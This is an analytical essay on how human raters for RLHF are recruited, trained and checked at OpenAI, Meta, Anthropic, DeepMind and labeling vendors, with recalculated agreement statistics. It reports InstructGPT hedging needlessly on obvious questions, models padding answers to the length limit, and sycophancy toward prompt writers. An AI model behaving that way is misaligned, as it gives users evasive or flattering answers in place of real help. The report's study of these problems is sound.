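In step 2, the main labeling, raters read each summary and wrote down what they took it to mean before seeing the post. In the invented summary "My sister told her friend that she had to move out," a reader who already knows from the post that the friend is moving out may not notice that "she" could mean the sister. Raters then read the post and recorded on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

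In step 3, raters received feedback on their work. Most comparisons went to a single rater, but 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used agreement on these shared questions as a crude measure of quality and showed raters cases where they had disagreed.

In step 4, the researchers labeled some comparisons themselves to see how often each rater agreed with them. They also calculated a confidence threshold for each rater, above which the rater's labels matched their own 80% of the time on average. To choose between reward models, they used only labels above these thresholds. The researchers' judgments therefore affected which reward model they used, as well as which raters they kept.

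Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room and during office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a researcher on a video call. OpenAI kept good raters for the whole project and fired the weakest. It made its procedures stricter over time, so it collected the early labels under looser ones.

Raters could reasonably disagree even with all this support. In one post, a woman planning her wedding worries that shopping for a dress will make her cry about her absent mother and offend her future mother-in-law. She also describes trouble with her bridal party. Summary A covers both the dresses and the bridal party, but describes her as doubting whether to try on dresses at all, which she never quite says. Summary B is accurate, but mentions only her fear of crying and causing offense. Four raters chose A and three chose B.

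The researchers picked this example to illustrate the conflict between accuracy and coverage. The instructions list essence first, which favors A, but they give no firm rules for such trade-offs, so a rater who chose B had not clearly broken a rule.

The training also did not stop raters from tending to favor longer summaries, and the models learned to write up to the length limit. The larger tuned model beat the human summary in 70% of comparisons, or 65% after adjusting for length. OpenAI didn't treat the preference for longer summaries as an error, since the right length depends on what the summary is for.

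### What the agreement figures measured

The 77% agreement with researchers comes from comparisons between two summaries by the same model, which OpenAI had trained only to imitate human summaries. Across all the data used to train the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues estimate agreement at 73%, weighting each rater by the number of labels they contributed. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

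The researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time on the subset that gave the 77% figure. The standard errors are two percentage points for the raters' figure and four for the researchers', so the difference could easily be chance and doesn't show that the raters had become better at the task than the researchers who trained them.

Measuring "labeler accuracy" by agreement with the researchers also limits how high the score can go, because when two researchers choose different summaries from a pair, a rater has to disagree with one of them.

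The researchers split on 27% of comparisons. On those, a rater matches exactly one of the two, which averages out at 50%. A rater who sided with the researchers every time they agreed would therefore score:

highest possible average agreement = 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.5 = 86.5%

The same reasoning makes the 77% look better. If x is how often the raters matched the researchers when the researchers agreed with each other, then 0.77 = 0.73x + 0.135, so x is about 87%. Sampling error makes this a rough estimate.

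The figures exclude any comparison where the rater or the researcher expressed indifference. This probably raises the agreement rates, because people are most likely to be indifferent when two summaries are close in quality. For example, if 20 of every 100 comparisons were excluded, and people forced to choose would have agreed on half of them, 77% agreement on the other 80 would fall to 72% on all 100.

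Stiennon and colleagues also checked for rater drift. In most batches, they included some comparisons between human summaries and summaries from the model trained to imitate them. Drift could change how often raters preferred the human summaries, but that rate stayed roughly constant, within the noise.

Before settling on four-way choices in its 2019 project, OpenAI had asked raters for scores from 1 to 10, but these drifted as raters got used to the model's changing output. Comparisons partly avoid this problem because raters judge each summary against another one.

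However, a constant share can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose raters prefer the human summary in 40 of 100 comparisons, then become stricter about accuracy, which moves 10 choices toward the human summaries, and fonder of length, which moves 10 the other way. The share is still 40%, but 20 labels have changed. The check also can't detect a mistake that raters have made from the start.

### Why training can't take all the credit

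Raw agreement rose from 46% in 2019, by the figure in the main text, to 77% in 2020. Most of that increase comes from offering two options instead of four. After the correction for chance, 77% of two-way choices scores 0.54. For 46% of four-way choices, the score is:

(0.46 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.28

The score for 2019 falls to 0.17 if the appendix table is right about researcher agreement on Reddit summaries.

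| Agreement on Reddit summaries | Options | Observed | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters with researchers, 2019 (main text) | 4 | 46% | 0.28 |
| Raters with researchers, 2019 (appendix table) | 4 | 38% | 0.17 |
| Researchers with each other, 2019 | 4 | 61% | 0.48 |
| Raters with researchers, 2020 (one subset) | 2 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Raters with researchers, 2020 (training data) | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |
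| Researchers with each other, 2020 (same subset as the 77%) | 2 | 73% | 0.46 |

The correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess, and other assumptions give different results. To pick a researcher's favorite out of four, a rater has to prefer it to each of the other three. If those three judgments were independent and each matched the researcher's 77% of the time, the rater would pick the researcher's favorite 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.77 = 46% of the time. This is the same as the figure in the 2019 main text, so on this assumption there was no improvement.

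The assumption is probably much too pessimistic, because all three judgments involve the same summary. Under it, the researchers' 73% agreement with each other on two-way choices would imply 39% on four-way choices, but they agreed 61% of the time in 2019. After the usual correction for chance, the researchers' agreement with each other was almost the same in both projects (0.48 and 0.46), while raters' agreement with the researchers rose. This improvement looks real, but OpenAI changed a great deal between the projects.

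| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | Freelancers working through Scale | About 80 contractors on hourly pay |
| Instructions | A few lines and a set of examples | Six qualities, a slang glossary and worked examples |
| Selection | Benchmark items, mostly with trusted raters' answers | Minimum speed and researcher agreement, then further dismissals |
| Feedback | Mainly left to Scale | Researchers' choices and reasons, chat, office hours and calls |
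| Timing | About 30 minutes for a label | Large batches |
| Task | Best of four | Better of two, after writing down what each summary seems to mean |
| Indifference | Not an option | Excluded from agreement figures |
| Summaries in the agreement sample | From untuned GPT-2 | For the 77%, from a larger model trained on human summaries |

Some of these changes could raise agreement without teaching raters anything. OpenAI rejected candidates who disagreed with the researchers too often, and later fired the weakest raters. Leaving out judgments where raters were indifferent removes many of the closest comparisons. The summaries were also better in 2020, and raters may find it easier to compare two decent summaries than four bad ones, although the researchers' own consistency provides no evidence of this.

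The researchers' judgments also changed. They had spent a long time comparing summaries and discussing disagreements with the first few raters before they wrote the instructions. If those raters persuaded them on some points, the standard moved toward the way raters already judged.

Feedback from the researchers probably explains part of the gain, because it addressed the problem they had found in 2019. But the published figures would look much the same if OpenAI had mainly become better at choosing raters.

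### InstructGPT and its reversed priorities

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to a wide range of user requests. They tuned GPT-3 on requests from OpenAI's customers and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 preference labels.

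OpenAI hired about 40 raters through Upwork and Scale, and kept the team small so that researchers could communicate with them closely. Some prompts were violent, sexual or political, so the company wanted people who would notice sensitive content and handle it well. It checked how closely candidates agreed with the researchers on whether a text was sensitive and how to rank several answers. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates listed the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to judge sensitive speech.

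The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The final choice was subjective, partly because OpenAI had no objective way to score what candidates said about their own abilities.

Ouyang and colleagues say much less about what happened after selection. They mention an onboarding process, detailed instructions for each task and a chat room for questions, but they don't describe practice batches or feedback as the 2020 paper does. The selected raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, no more often than a separate group who had not taken the screening test.

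For the ranking cutoff, OpenAI looked for candidates who already agreed with its researchers about 75% of the time, close to the rate that raters in the summary project reached after training. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the tasks were different and the candidates had detailed instructions. Still, a developer can get fairly high agreement with its researchers by selecting raters who already agree with them, which is a reason for caution about the 2020 figures.

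All 19 raters who responded to an optional survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, but raters who find instructions clear can evidently still choose different answers.

The instructions also changed during the project, as the researchers corrected confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure. At first, for example, they asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful. That required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer, so they replaced the question with more specific ones, such as whether the answer contained violent content or insulted a protected group.

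When raters labeled data to train the models, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. An answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless could still rank higher, unless it dealt with a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice.

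Suppose a user asks for an advertisement claiming that a herbal tea cures insomnia. Answer A is a lively advertisement that makes the claim. Answer B promotes the tea as a pleasant bedtime drink and explains that it can't promise a cure. Under the training priorities, a rater should choose A because it does what the user asked, but in the final evaluation the same rater should choose B because A makes a false medical claim.

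How often raters agree with researchers therefore depends on which instructions both are following. A rater who had learned the training priorities thoroughly would have to set them aside for the evaluation, and might at first do worse than someone new to the project. The researchers reversed the priorities deliberately. They said that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training a model to put these first would require difficult decisions about when it should refuse a request, which they left for later work.

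Instructions can also cause problems when raters follow them. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had a fairly obvious answer. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", a willingness to admit uncertainty. Raters may therefore have favored cautious answers, and the reward model may have learned to do the same.

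Ouyang and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the hedging arose because raters followed OpenAI's advice, whereas the copying problem in 2019 arose because raters used a shortcut that OpenAI never intended. Closer agreement with the researchers might have reduced the copying, but it could have made the hedging worse. They called for more study of exactly how different instructions and interfaces affect the labels and, ultimately, the model's behavior.

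## What other developers and dataset builders have disclosed

Papers from Meta, Anthropic and DeepMind describe widely different ways of preparing people to judge model outputs. For a dataset released in 2025, Meta gave raters lessons, quizzes and tests with a pass mark. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. That same year, DeepMind's teams put more effort into choosing raters and making the questions easier. Anthropic and DeepMind may work differently now.

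### How Meta trained raters for MENLO

Whitehouse and colleagues built the MENLO dataset to measure whether a model writes as a native speaker would. It has 6,423 prompts in 47 language varieties, such as Mexican Spanish and romanized Hindi, with two model answers to each. Raters graded both answers from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities: fluency, tone, tone that suits the place, and facts that suit the place. The grades also provide a preference label, since the answer with the higher grade counts as preferred.

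The guidelines break each quality into parts that are easier to judge. For example, an answer with a helpful tone has to follow the user's instructions and offer emotional support. An answer about local facts has to be accurate, relevant and complete, and it loses marks for explaining what any local would know.

Meta used two groups of raters. An outside vendor supplied three raters per language, all of whom had to pass a fluency test. Three was presumably the number at any one time, since the dataset's statistics list more than 400 raters for each quality. Meta also hired one expert for each of 43 languages, after a half-hour interview.

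The researchers sent the experts the guidelines in advance, then taught the guidelines in live sessions, which they recorded. The vendor made a walkthrough video, clarification documents and practice quizzes for its own raters. The researchers added a qualification quiz for those raters, with questions about the guidelines and sample answers to rate.

Both groups then took a practice test for each of the four qualities. Raters had to score at least 80% against the researchers' own grades, and anyone who scored lower went through retraining.

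A rater who passes after retraining may not have learned anything from it. Suppose passing requires matching the researchers on 16 of 20 items, and a rater would match them on 70% of such items in the long run. This rater has about a 24% chance of passing on one attempt and about a 42% chance of passing at least once in two, even if the retraining had no effect. A longer test would make a lucky pass less likely.

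The practice tests used English examples, so they could show that a Thai rater understood the guidelines, but not that she could apply them to Thai. The researchers probably had little choice, since they spoke the five pilot languages (Bengali, German, Hindi, Italian and Russian) but are unlikely to have been able to grade test items in all the other varieties.

Once production began, the experts supplied the gold answers, and Meta compared the vendor's grades with those answers to find systematic errors. The researchers therefore had limited power to impose their own judgments on the raters. A Thai expert who had passed the English test still had to rely on her own judgment of Thai.

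Throughout the project, the researchers held question sessions once a week with the vendor's raters and two or three times a week with the experts. Both groups could also send difficult questions to a shared log. The experts filled in a survey after each task and commented on the guidelines, the prompts and the models' answers, so they could correct the researchers as well as receive feedback.

Whitehouse and colleagues do not compare trained raters with untrained ones. Their closest comparison is between their pilot, where 75% of pairs of ratings were within one point of each other, and the final dataset, where 80% were. Between the two, Meta rewrote the prompts, clarified the guidelines, built a new labeling tool and went from five languages to 47, so the increase can't be credited to training.

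The gains also varied by criterion and language. Agreement on locally suitable tone rose from 75% to 84% across the five pilot languages, but fell from 79% to 71% in Italian. Agreement on local facts, which raters can most easily check, was 78% both times.

Chance alone could produce much of this agreement. MENLO's grades average 3.8, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Two people drawing grades at random from a plausible distribution with that average and spread would differ by at most a point roughly 64% of the time.

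### What an alpha of 0.84 leaves open

MENLO's raters reached a high Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, which Whitehouse and colleagues contrast with 0.54 for PARIKSHA, an earlier dataset in ten Indian languages. A high alpha shows that raters applied the guidelines similarly, but following them may not lead raters to choose the answer a reader would call better.

One published example is a question in Danish about how to read tiny writing on one's wrist during an exam. One answer declines to help with cheating and offers study tips. The other suggests where to put the writing so invigilators are less likely to notice it, but also advises checking the exam rules. The example comes from the fair-tone part of the dataset, where the guidelines ask for language that isn't preachy. The refusal received a 2, a "minor failure", and the cheating tips received a 4.

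Raters who had learned these guidelines well could easily agree on those grades. A developer collecting labels on harmlessness would want the opposite preference.

Another rubric gives credit for using "unique tools (e.g. Reels plugin)" when relevant. Reels is Meta's short-video service, and few native speakers would count its use as part of good tone unless told to.

High alpha on grades also doesn't guarantee that raters agree on which answer is better. If one rater gives two answers a 4 and a 3, and another gives them a 3 and a 4, their grades for each answer differ by only one point. On an ordered scale, alpha counts these as small disagreements, even though the raters prefer different answers.

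The same paper's tests of automatic judges show how large the gap can be. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, graded answers one at a time, its alpha with the human raters was 0.79. But its grades matched the human labels only 31% of the time and implied the correct winner or tie in 40% of pairs. If the calculation pooled the model's grades with those of several humans who agreed with each other, that would explain part of the high alpha.

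The 0.84 is also hard to reconcile with the 80%. If 20% of pairs of ratings differ by at least two points, the average squared difference between ratings of the same answer is at least 0.20 × 2² = 0.8. For two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset, the expected squared difference is twice the variance, or 2 × 1.2² = 2.88. The version of alpha that uses squared differences in points could then be no higher than:

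alpha = 1 − 0.8 / 2.88 = 0.72

The team may have used a version of alpha that measures distance differently, or calculated the two figures from different sets of ratings. Comparing the 0.84 with alphas from other projects, including PARIKSHA's, would be unwise without knowing which it did.

The MENLO researchers trained a judge on their labels and used it to tune a small model. In ten languages, human raters preferred the tuned model's answers 56% of the time and the original model's 35% of the time, and the rest were ties. So a model could learn the standard in the labels, and human raters could recognize it. But those raters used the same guidelines that the labels were based on, so their preferences can't show whether the guidelines were right.

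### Anthropic's lighter instructions

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected about 160,000 comparisons for an early assistant. Raters chatted with a model about whatever they liked and, at each turn, chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two.

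The researchers expected human feedback to be most valuable where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as rules. They therefore chose conversation, a familiar task, and largely let raters use their own ideas of helpfulness and harm. They hoped a large, varied dataset would give as good a return on their money as a smaller one with more checking.

Anthropic recruited raters through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Its researchers looked at the conversations of the most prolific raters, about 20 people who had produced roughly 80% of the data, and kept working with those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be better judges of the model's replies. Anthropic did not select raters by how often they agreed with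 researchers.

The written instructions also included a page of worked examples that raters on the helpfulness task could open. In one, a user asks for the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. The instructions call a reply that quotes an exact price "a terrible response", because the model had no access to flight prices. Their preferred reply admits this and estimates a few hundred dollars from the distance. Another example warns against replies in which the model makes up a statistic about pet owners or claims to have a son who is good with animals.

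Anthropic also spoke daily on Slack with a group of about 30 regular raters, discussing difficult cases. It once sent them advice on more advanced ways to test the model, such as asking it why it is important to put machine screws in pasta. Bai and colleagues describe no formal check of whether raters followed the advice, and no practice batch, pass mark for labels or gold items.

This may have affected accuracy. The longer instructions told raters to check specific claims and to be very suspicious of web links, because the model often invented them. Yet raters often preferred replies with links that didn't work, which Bai and colleagues describe as probably among the simplest "lies" to expose. It isn't clear how many raters had read the longer page by then, and the researchers say they didn't expect much fact-checking. A practice batch with a few dead links would have shown whether raters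 were following the warning.

When the researchers later judged about 320 of the examples themselves, they agreed with the raters about 63% of the time, with a margin of error of about five points. Corrected for chance, that agreement is 0.26, compared with 0.54 for the 77% agreement in OpenAI's summary project. Bai and colleagues suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

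They call 63% poor compared with OpenAI's results, but the comparison is weak evidence about training. Choosing between two replies in an open-ended conversation may be harder than choosing between two summaries of a post the rater has just read. The figure of about 73% that Ouyang and colleagues report for their working raters is also a different measure, inter-rater agreement.

Anthropic considered the usual quality checks, but they didn't suit the task. Gold items require many raters to label the same items, and each of Anthropic's raters was having a different conversation. The company also kept updating the models, so the replies that raters compared kept changing.

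Anthropic's researchers tried having raters review one another's conversations. Raters who brought up difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, because choosing between two replies became harder as the conversation became more sophisticated. If Anthropic had ranked its raters by agreement, it would have penalized people for asking the model hard questions, which are useful in the training data.

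The researchers also looked at whether raters who did well as reviewers were the ones who wrote good conversations, and found little connection. This counts against their guess that good writers make good judges, but doesn't refute it, since the review scores were noisy. Still, Anthropic had chosen its regular raters for their writing without establishing that good writing was linked to accurate labels.

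### DeepMind's selected raters and simpler questions

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that supports its answers with quotations from web pages. Raters compared two answers at a time. They first judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether its quotation was enough to show that the answer was true, then chose the one they preferred or called it a tie.

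An answer can be plausible without being supported by the passage it quotes. When asked for the most famous building in Rennes, GopherCite named the cathedral and quoted a passage describing it as a Roman Catholic church with protected status since 1906. This counted as plausible but not supported, since the passage doesn't mention fame.

To join one DeepMind project, contractors had to pass a screening test, which selected raters but did not train them. They rated a set of items and had to agree with the researchers' preferences on 85% of them. DeepMind called those who passed "super raters", added to the group over time, and took all the project's training data from them.

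DeepMind's 85% pass mark is surprisingly high, given that even an ideal rater could have averaged only 86.5% on one set of OpenAI's summary comparisons. If DeepMind's test had contained comparisons that close, hardly anyone would have passed. Either its comparisons were clearer, or the quotations made it easier to see which answer was better.

Menick and colleagues point out that a rater can check a short quotation much faster than a whole web page, but they warn that a claim may be false even if the evidence supports it. The guidelines told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they already knew it was false, so a rater who didn't know would still accept an answer backed by a misleading quotation.

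DeepMind described its chatbot Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Sparrow had 23 rules, such as not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. In one task, raters chose the best of several replies. In another, they saw a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and recorded whether it had. The researchers kept the rules short and wrote each one so that a rater could understand it without having read the others.

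Sparrow's raters clicked through an interactive tutorial before starting, and the researchers used comprehension checks to improve data quality. Raters still disagreed about whether Sparrow had broken a rule. The researchers attribute some of the disagreement to ambiguous or incomplete requirements. They also say that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to tell whether the evidence supported a statement. A tutorial that explains the rules can't teach raters enough medicine to judge, for example, whether a quotation supports a claim about a drug.

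*Safe RLHF* (2023) offers some evidence that simpler questions raise agreement between raters. When raters gave one overall preference covering both helpfulness and safety, they agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged the two qualities separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Assuming chance agreement of 50%, chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.23 to 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.33 for safety. The researchers say they kept the rest of the labeling process the same, so the increase probably didn't come from better training.

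When raters judge helpfulness and safety in separate questions, the developer decides how much safety is worth when the two conflict, and does so later, when training the model. Raters can agree more often simply because nobody is asking them about the part on which they differ. Separate questions are useful if the developer wants to set the balance itself, but less so if it was asking people in order to find out what balance they would choose.

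### Heavy training or raters' own judgment

The best argument for light instruction is that a reward model can be more reliable than the labels it learns from. Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, although it had learned only from the raters' choices. This can happen if many of the raters' mistakes follow no pattern, as when one rater overlooks a wrong date and another misreads a question, because the model then learns mostly from what the choices have in common.

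If 51 raters each have a 65% chance of choosing the better answer, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 99% of the time. But if most raters make the same mistake, more labels make the result worse. On comparisons where each rater has only a 35% chance of being right, the majority of 51 will be right about 1% of the time. Collecting more comparisons with dead links would have trained Anthropic's model to favor links even more strongly.

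In one of Anthropic's tests, the reward model made the kind of mistake that a hurried rater might make with the sunlight question. The test question was how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the writer admitted not knowing and suggested a web search. The other reply was detailed and well written but gave the wrong number of electors. The researchers considered the honest reply better, but the reward model strongly preferred the other one. They think this may be because people wrote both replies, while the model was trained only on machine-written text, so the raters may not have caused the mistake.

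Heavy training is useful when raters make the same mistakes and the researchers know what those mistakes are. For example, researchers can put a dead link in a practice batch and explain why it matters. If the mistakes differ from rater to rater, heavy training is a poor use of money, since a developer may get the same improvement by buying more labels. Heavy training can also cause raters to share a new mistake, because they all learn from the same guidelines and worked examples. Anthropic's approach carried less of this risk, as did Meta's decision to let native speakers set the reference answers in their own languages.

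Light instruction is also meant to preserve a variety of views. Anthropic hoped for diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd", but about 20 people supplied most of the labels. Of the 28 regular raters who answered a survey, 19 were white and none was over 54. Light instruction therefore preserved the views of a small group, mostly hired in one country. Anyone who wants labels to represent the public has to recruit more widely, however little training the raters get.

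The better approach therefore depends partly on what the labels are for. Lessons and tests like Meta's suit a developer that wants one consistent policy, but not one that wants users' own preferences, because a native speaker who has learned to reward the Reels plugin no longer shows what native speakers like. For factual accuracy, it probably helps more to give raters evidence and time to check it, and to correct misleading habits that many of them share.

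None of these projects had two groups of raters do the same task with different amounts of training.

The table lists what each project disclosed. For GopherCite and Sparrow, a dash means the paper's main section on human ratings does not describe the step. Both papers give further details in appendices.

| Project | Guidelines | Practice | Pass mark | Source of reference answers | Later feedback |
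|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MENLO (Meta, 2025) | Rubrics for four qualities, with examples | Vendor quizzes, then practice tests in English | 80%, with retraining below it | Researchers for the tests, expert raters during production | Weekly or more frequent sessions, question log, checks against experts |
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Basic instructions and a page of worked examples | Not disclosed | None for labels; researchers reviewed conversations | None used to check raters | Daily contact with regular raters on Slack |
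| GopherCite (DeepMind, 2022) | Definitions of "plausible" and "supported" | — | 85% agreement on the preferred answer | Researchers | — |
| Sparrow (DeepMind, 2022) | Short rules, one at a time | Interactive tutorial | Comprehension checks, mark — | — | — |

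## What labeling vendors and their workers have disclosed

Developers often leave part of the training to the companies that supply the raters. Meta relied on its vendor's quizzes for MENLO, and OpenAI relied on Scale AI's benchmark items in 2019. Vendors publish sample guidelines, advice to customers and sales pages. Their raters have described the work to journalists and in lawsuits, often under pseudonyms because their contracts forbid them to discuss it.

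Vendors have a commercial interest in describing their training favorably, and raters who talk to a reporter or join a lawsuit are more likely than most to have had a bad experience. The raters' accounts can show what happened on some projects, but not how common it is.

### Mercor's sample guidelines

Mercor started in 2023 as a hiring platform and now recruits professionals to produce training data for AI companies. Its *Example RLHF guidelines* are a template for a two-month project. In one version, raters receive topics in their own field, write a prompt, rank the model's answers and explain the ranking in writing. In the other, they rank answers to prompts the customer already has.

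Mercor's raters rank answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order of priority. OpenAI set similar priorities for InstructGPT's training data. Mercor defines a helpful answer as one that follows the rater's instructions and helps solve the task. An accurate answer contains correct information, doesn't mislead the user and includes everything relevant.

These rules don't settle the sunlight comparison, because raters could use them to defend either answer. One rater might choose the elegant answer because helpfulness comes first and they find its fuller explanation more helpful. Another might choose the plain answer because they think one with the wrong travel time helps nobody.

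The written explanations would show that the two raters disagree about what "helpful" means, and the project could then fix the definition. Mercor also asks raters to describe any trade-off they made, such as ranking a more accurate but somewhat harmful answer above a safer, less accurate one. It doesn't say how much harm a gain in accuracy can justify, so whoever reviews the explanation has to decide.

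Raters who write prompts in their own field are more likely to know the right answer. But Lambert, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. The worry is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. A doctor who hints in her prompt that she favors a certain treatment may prefer the answer that recommends it.

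Mercor promises regular check-ins and feedback sessions. The ranking steps in its template don't include a practice batch, a test or a pass mark, although a real project could easily add them.

### Vendors' advice and quality claims

Mercor tells raters that the customer wants to learn which responses people prefer, then gives them a fixed order of criteria. Toloka, another data-labeling company, similarly describes RLHF in its *Complete guide to RLHF for LLMs* as teaching a model what people tend to prefer, but advises customers to have raters apply written criteria and set aside their personal preferences. If raters follow that advice, their ratings reflect the developer's policy rather than their own preferences.

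Toloka tells customers that when raters disagree a lot, the problem is usually the guidelines, not the raters. This is often true, and as Toloka warns, small ambiguities can push raters toward superficial cues. But Toloka supplies the raters, so it benefits from this explanation, which also overlooks disagreement that comes from real differences in taste.

OpenTrain AI, a marketplace for hiring raters, claims in its marketing material, *RLHF Services*, that its raters pass "live calibration tests" and maintain agreement with each other of 92% or more across batches. The company doesn't describe the tests, say which items or raters the figure covers, say whether the figure is corrected for chance agreement, or report how accurate the labels were.

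In one place, OpenTrain's sales page gives 92% as the minimum agreement its raters maintain, and in another it gives 92% as their average. Customers can have the raters work in the customer's own software, so the data stays there. OpenTrain doesn't explain how it would measure agreement on those projects, so the figure may come only from projects it manages itself.

An agreement rate of 92% would be remarkable if OpenTrain's raters were comparing two answers. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other that often only on comparisons they had discussed. OpenTrain's raters could still reach 92% if one answer was clearly better in most of their comparisons.

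The figure could also include other kinds of work. OpenTrain sells failure tagging, in which raters mark answers that contain some fault. Suppose two raters each tag 5% of answers, completely at random. They agree whenever both tag an answer or both leave it alone:

chance agreement = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%

On that task, 92% agreement gives a chance-corrected score of only 0.16, whereas it would give 0.84 on two-way choices with chance agreement of 50%.

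Lambert gives buyers another reason to ask for the data behind such claims. He writes that some data companies have listed customers they never worked with, and that others delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. He doesn't name the companies.

Vendors also advertise how selective they are. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (October 2026) reports that Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of its talent pool. Applicants to such platforms first do a video interview with an AI avatar, which assesses the technical depth of their answers, their pacing and their enunciation. A low acceptance rate mostly reflects a large number of applicants, and people who speak fluently in an interview may be no better at spotting errors.

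### What raters say about their training

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with people who had worked for Outlier, Scale AI's platform for language-model work, or for its competitors. One of them, John, joined Outlier in Britain in December 2024, shortly before starting a PhD in literature. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. At his starting rate of $15 an hour, he earned at most $11.25 an hour once training is included, and he told AlgorithmWatch that this put him below the minimum wage. He once spent two hours preparing for a project that never started.

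John's figures of 12 hours of training for 36 hours of work don't show how long any one project's training lasted or whether it improved his labels. Workers in Portugal, the US, Argentina and Germany also told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier mostly didn't pay for training and meetings. Outlier warned in some of its British job advertisements that lower rates might apply during onboarding. The company replied to AlgorithmWatch's accusations of wage theft but didn't answer its specific questions.

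AlgorithmWatch also quotes a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who worked an average of 22.7 hours a week and received no pay for 7.8 of them, or about a third. The 7.8 hours include all unpaid time on the platform, and the quoted passage has no separate figure for training.

The sociologist Antonio Casilli told AlgorithmWatch that workers on these platforms mostly train themselves, at their own expense. Time they spend reading the guidelines carefully is therefore unpaid, and the project may end before they have earned enough to make up for it.

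Projects can be very short. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a 2026 feature, which another site carries under the title *你可能會是下個目標* ("You may be the next target"). One of them, whom he calls Katya, joined a Mercor project that paused two days after she started and ended a few days later. Mercor then emailed her at 6:30 on a Sunday evening to offer her a job evaluating chatbot conversations, with an introductory video call to begin 45 minutes after she signed.

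Many of the people Dzieza interviewed wrote prompts or scoring criteria, so their experience may not match that of raters who only compare answers. Nearly all of them said that projects became more demanding over time, while the time allowed and the pay fell. A retail expert who wrote prompts that a model would fail had eight hours for each task at first, then five, then three and a half. Several professionals complained of contradictory instructions from inexperienced managers.

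None of the workers' accounts includes a figure for how often guidelines changed, but an increase in requirements counts as a change. A rater who learned the first version well may have to unlearn part of it, with less time to do so.

Feedback also seems to vary widely. People who joined Mercor early told Dzieza that it had human supervisors they could ask questions, which was unusual among these platforms. But a television producer, whom Dzieza calls Chris, said that a request for guidance could be answered with a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes and the words "Use your judgment." On a later Mercor video-tagging project, thousands of workers found that the support and help channels had disappeared and that they had no team leads.

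Victoria, a communications expert who spoke to Bianet, described her onboarding as steep, isolating and without human guidance, though she eventually got used to the work. A graduate in Germany told AlgorithmWatch about long periods without new tasks or feedback. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the regular feedback sessions in Mercor's template, but they come from several companies and different kinds of work.

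Some raters receive a penalty without an explanation. A worker in India compared pairs of answers for Outlier for around five hours a day over about three days. The company then emailed the worker that the account was suspended for breaching its policy, and never paid for the work. The worker asked for a reason and got no proper response.

### Whether raters know the subject

Vendors increasingly recruit people who already know the subject. According to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), Outlier advertised up to $180 an hour for doctors in the US to evaluate AI answers. Cardiologists design complex heart cases, review a model's reports and rank its answers. Toloka recommends specialists for code, medicine and law because it considers general raters' judgments noisier in those fields.

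Other labeling work is more general. Nieman Lab spoke to journalists working on Outlier, a platform where tasks include grading the factual accuracy and grammar of answers. A reporter may be good at checking sources but lack the knowledge to judge a medical answer.

In Katya's second Mercor project, many of the conversations seemed to come from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing English, and she had to judge whether the chatbot's tone was appropriate. A fluent English speaker could judge the grammar but might not know what tone those users would find encouraging.

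The people who review expert raters' work aren't necessarily experts themselves. Mid-career professionals told Dzieza that their managers, some barely out of university, hardly understood the fields they were trying to automate. Feedback from such a manager could make a lawyer's legal judgments worse.

None of these sources measures how often raters judge subjects they don't know. They also contain little about Google's raters. AlgorithmWatch, which saw an internal document listing Google as an Outlier client, presumed that the work was for Gemini, Google's family of models. Its article describes no training for raters on Google's projects.

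### The lawsuits over training time

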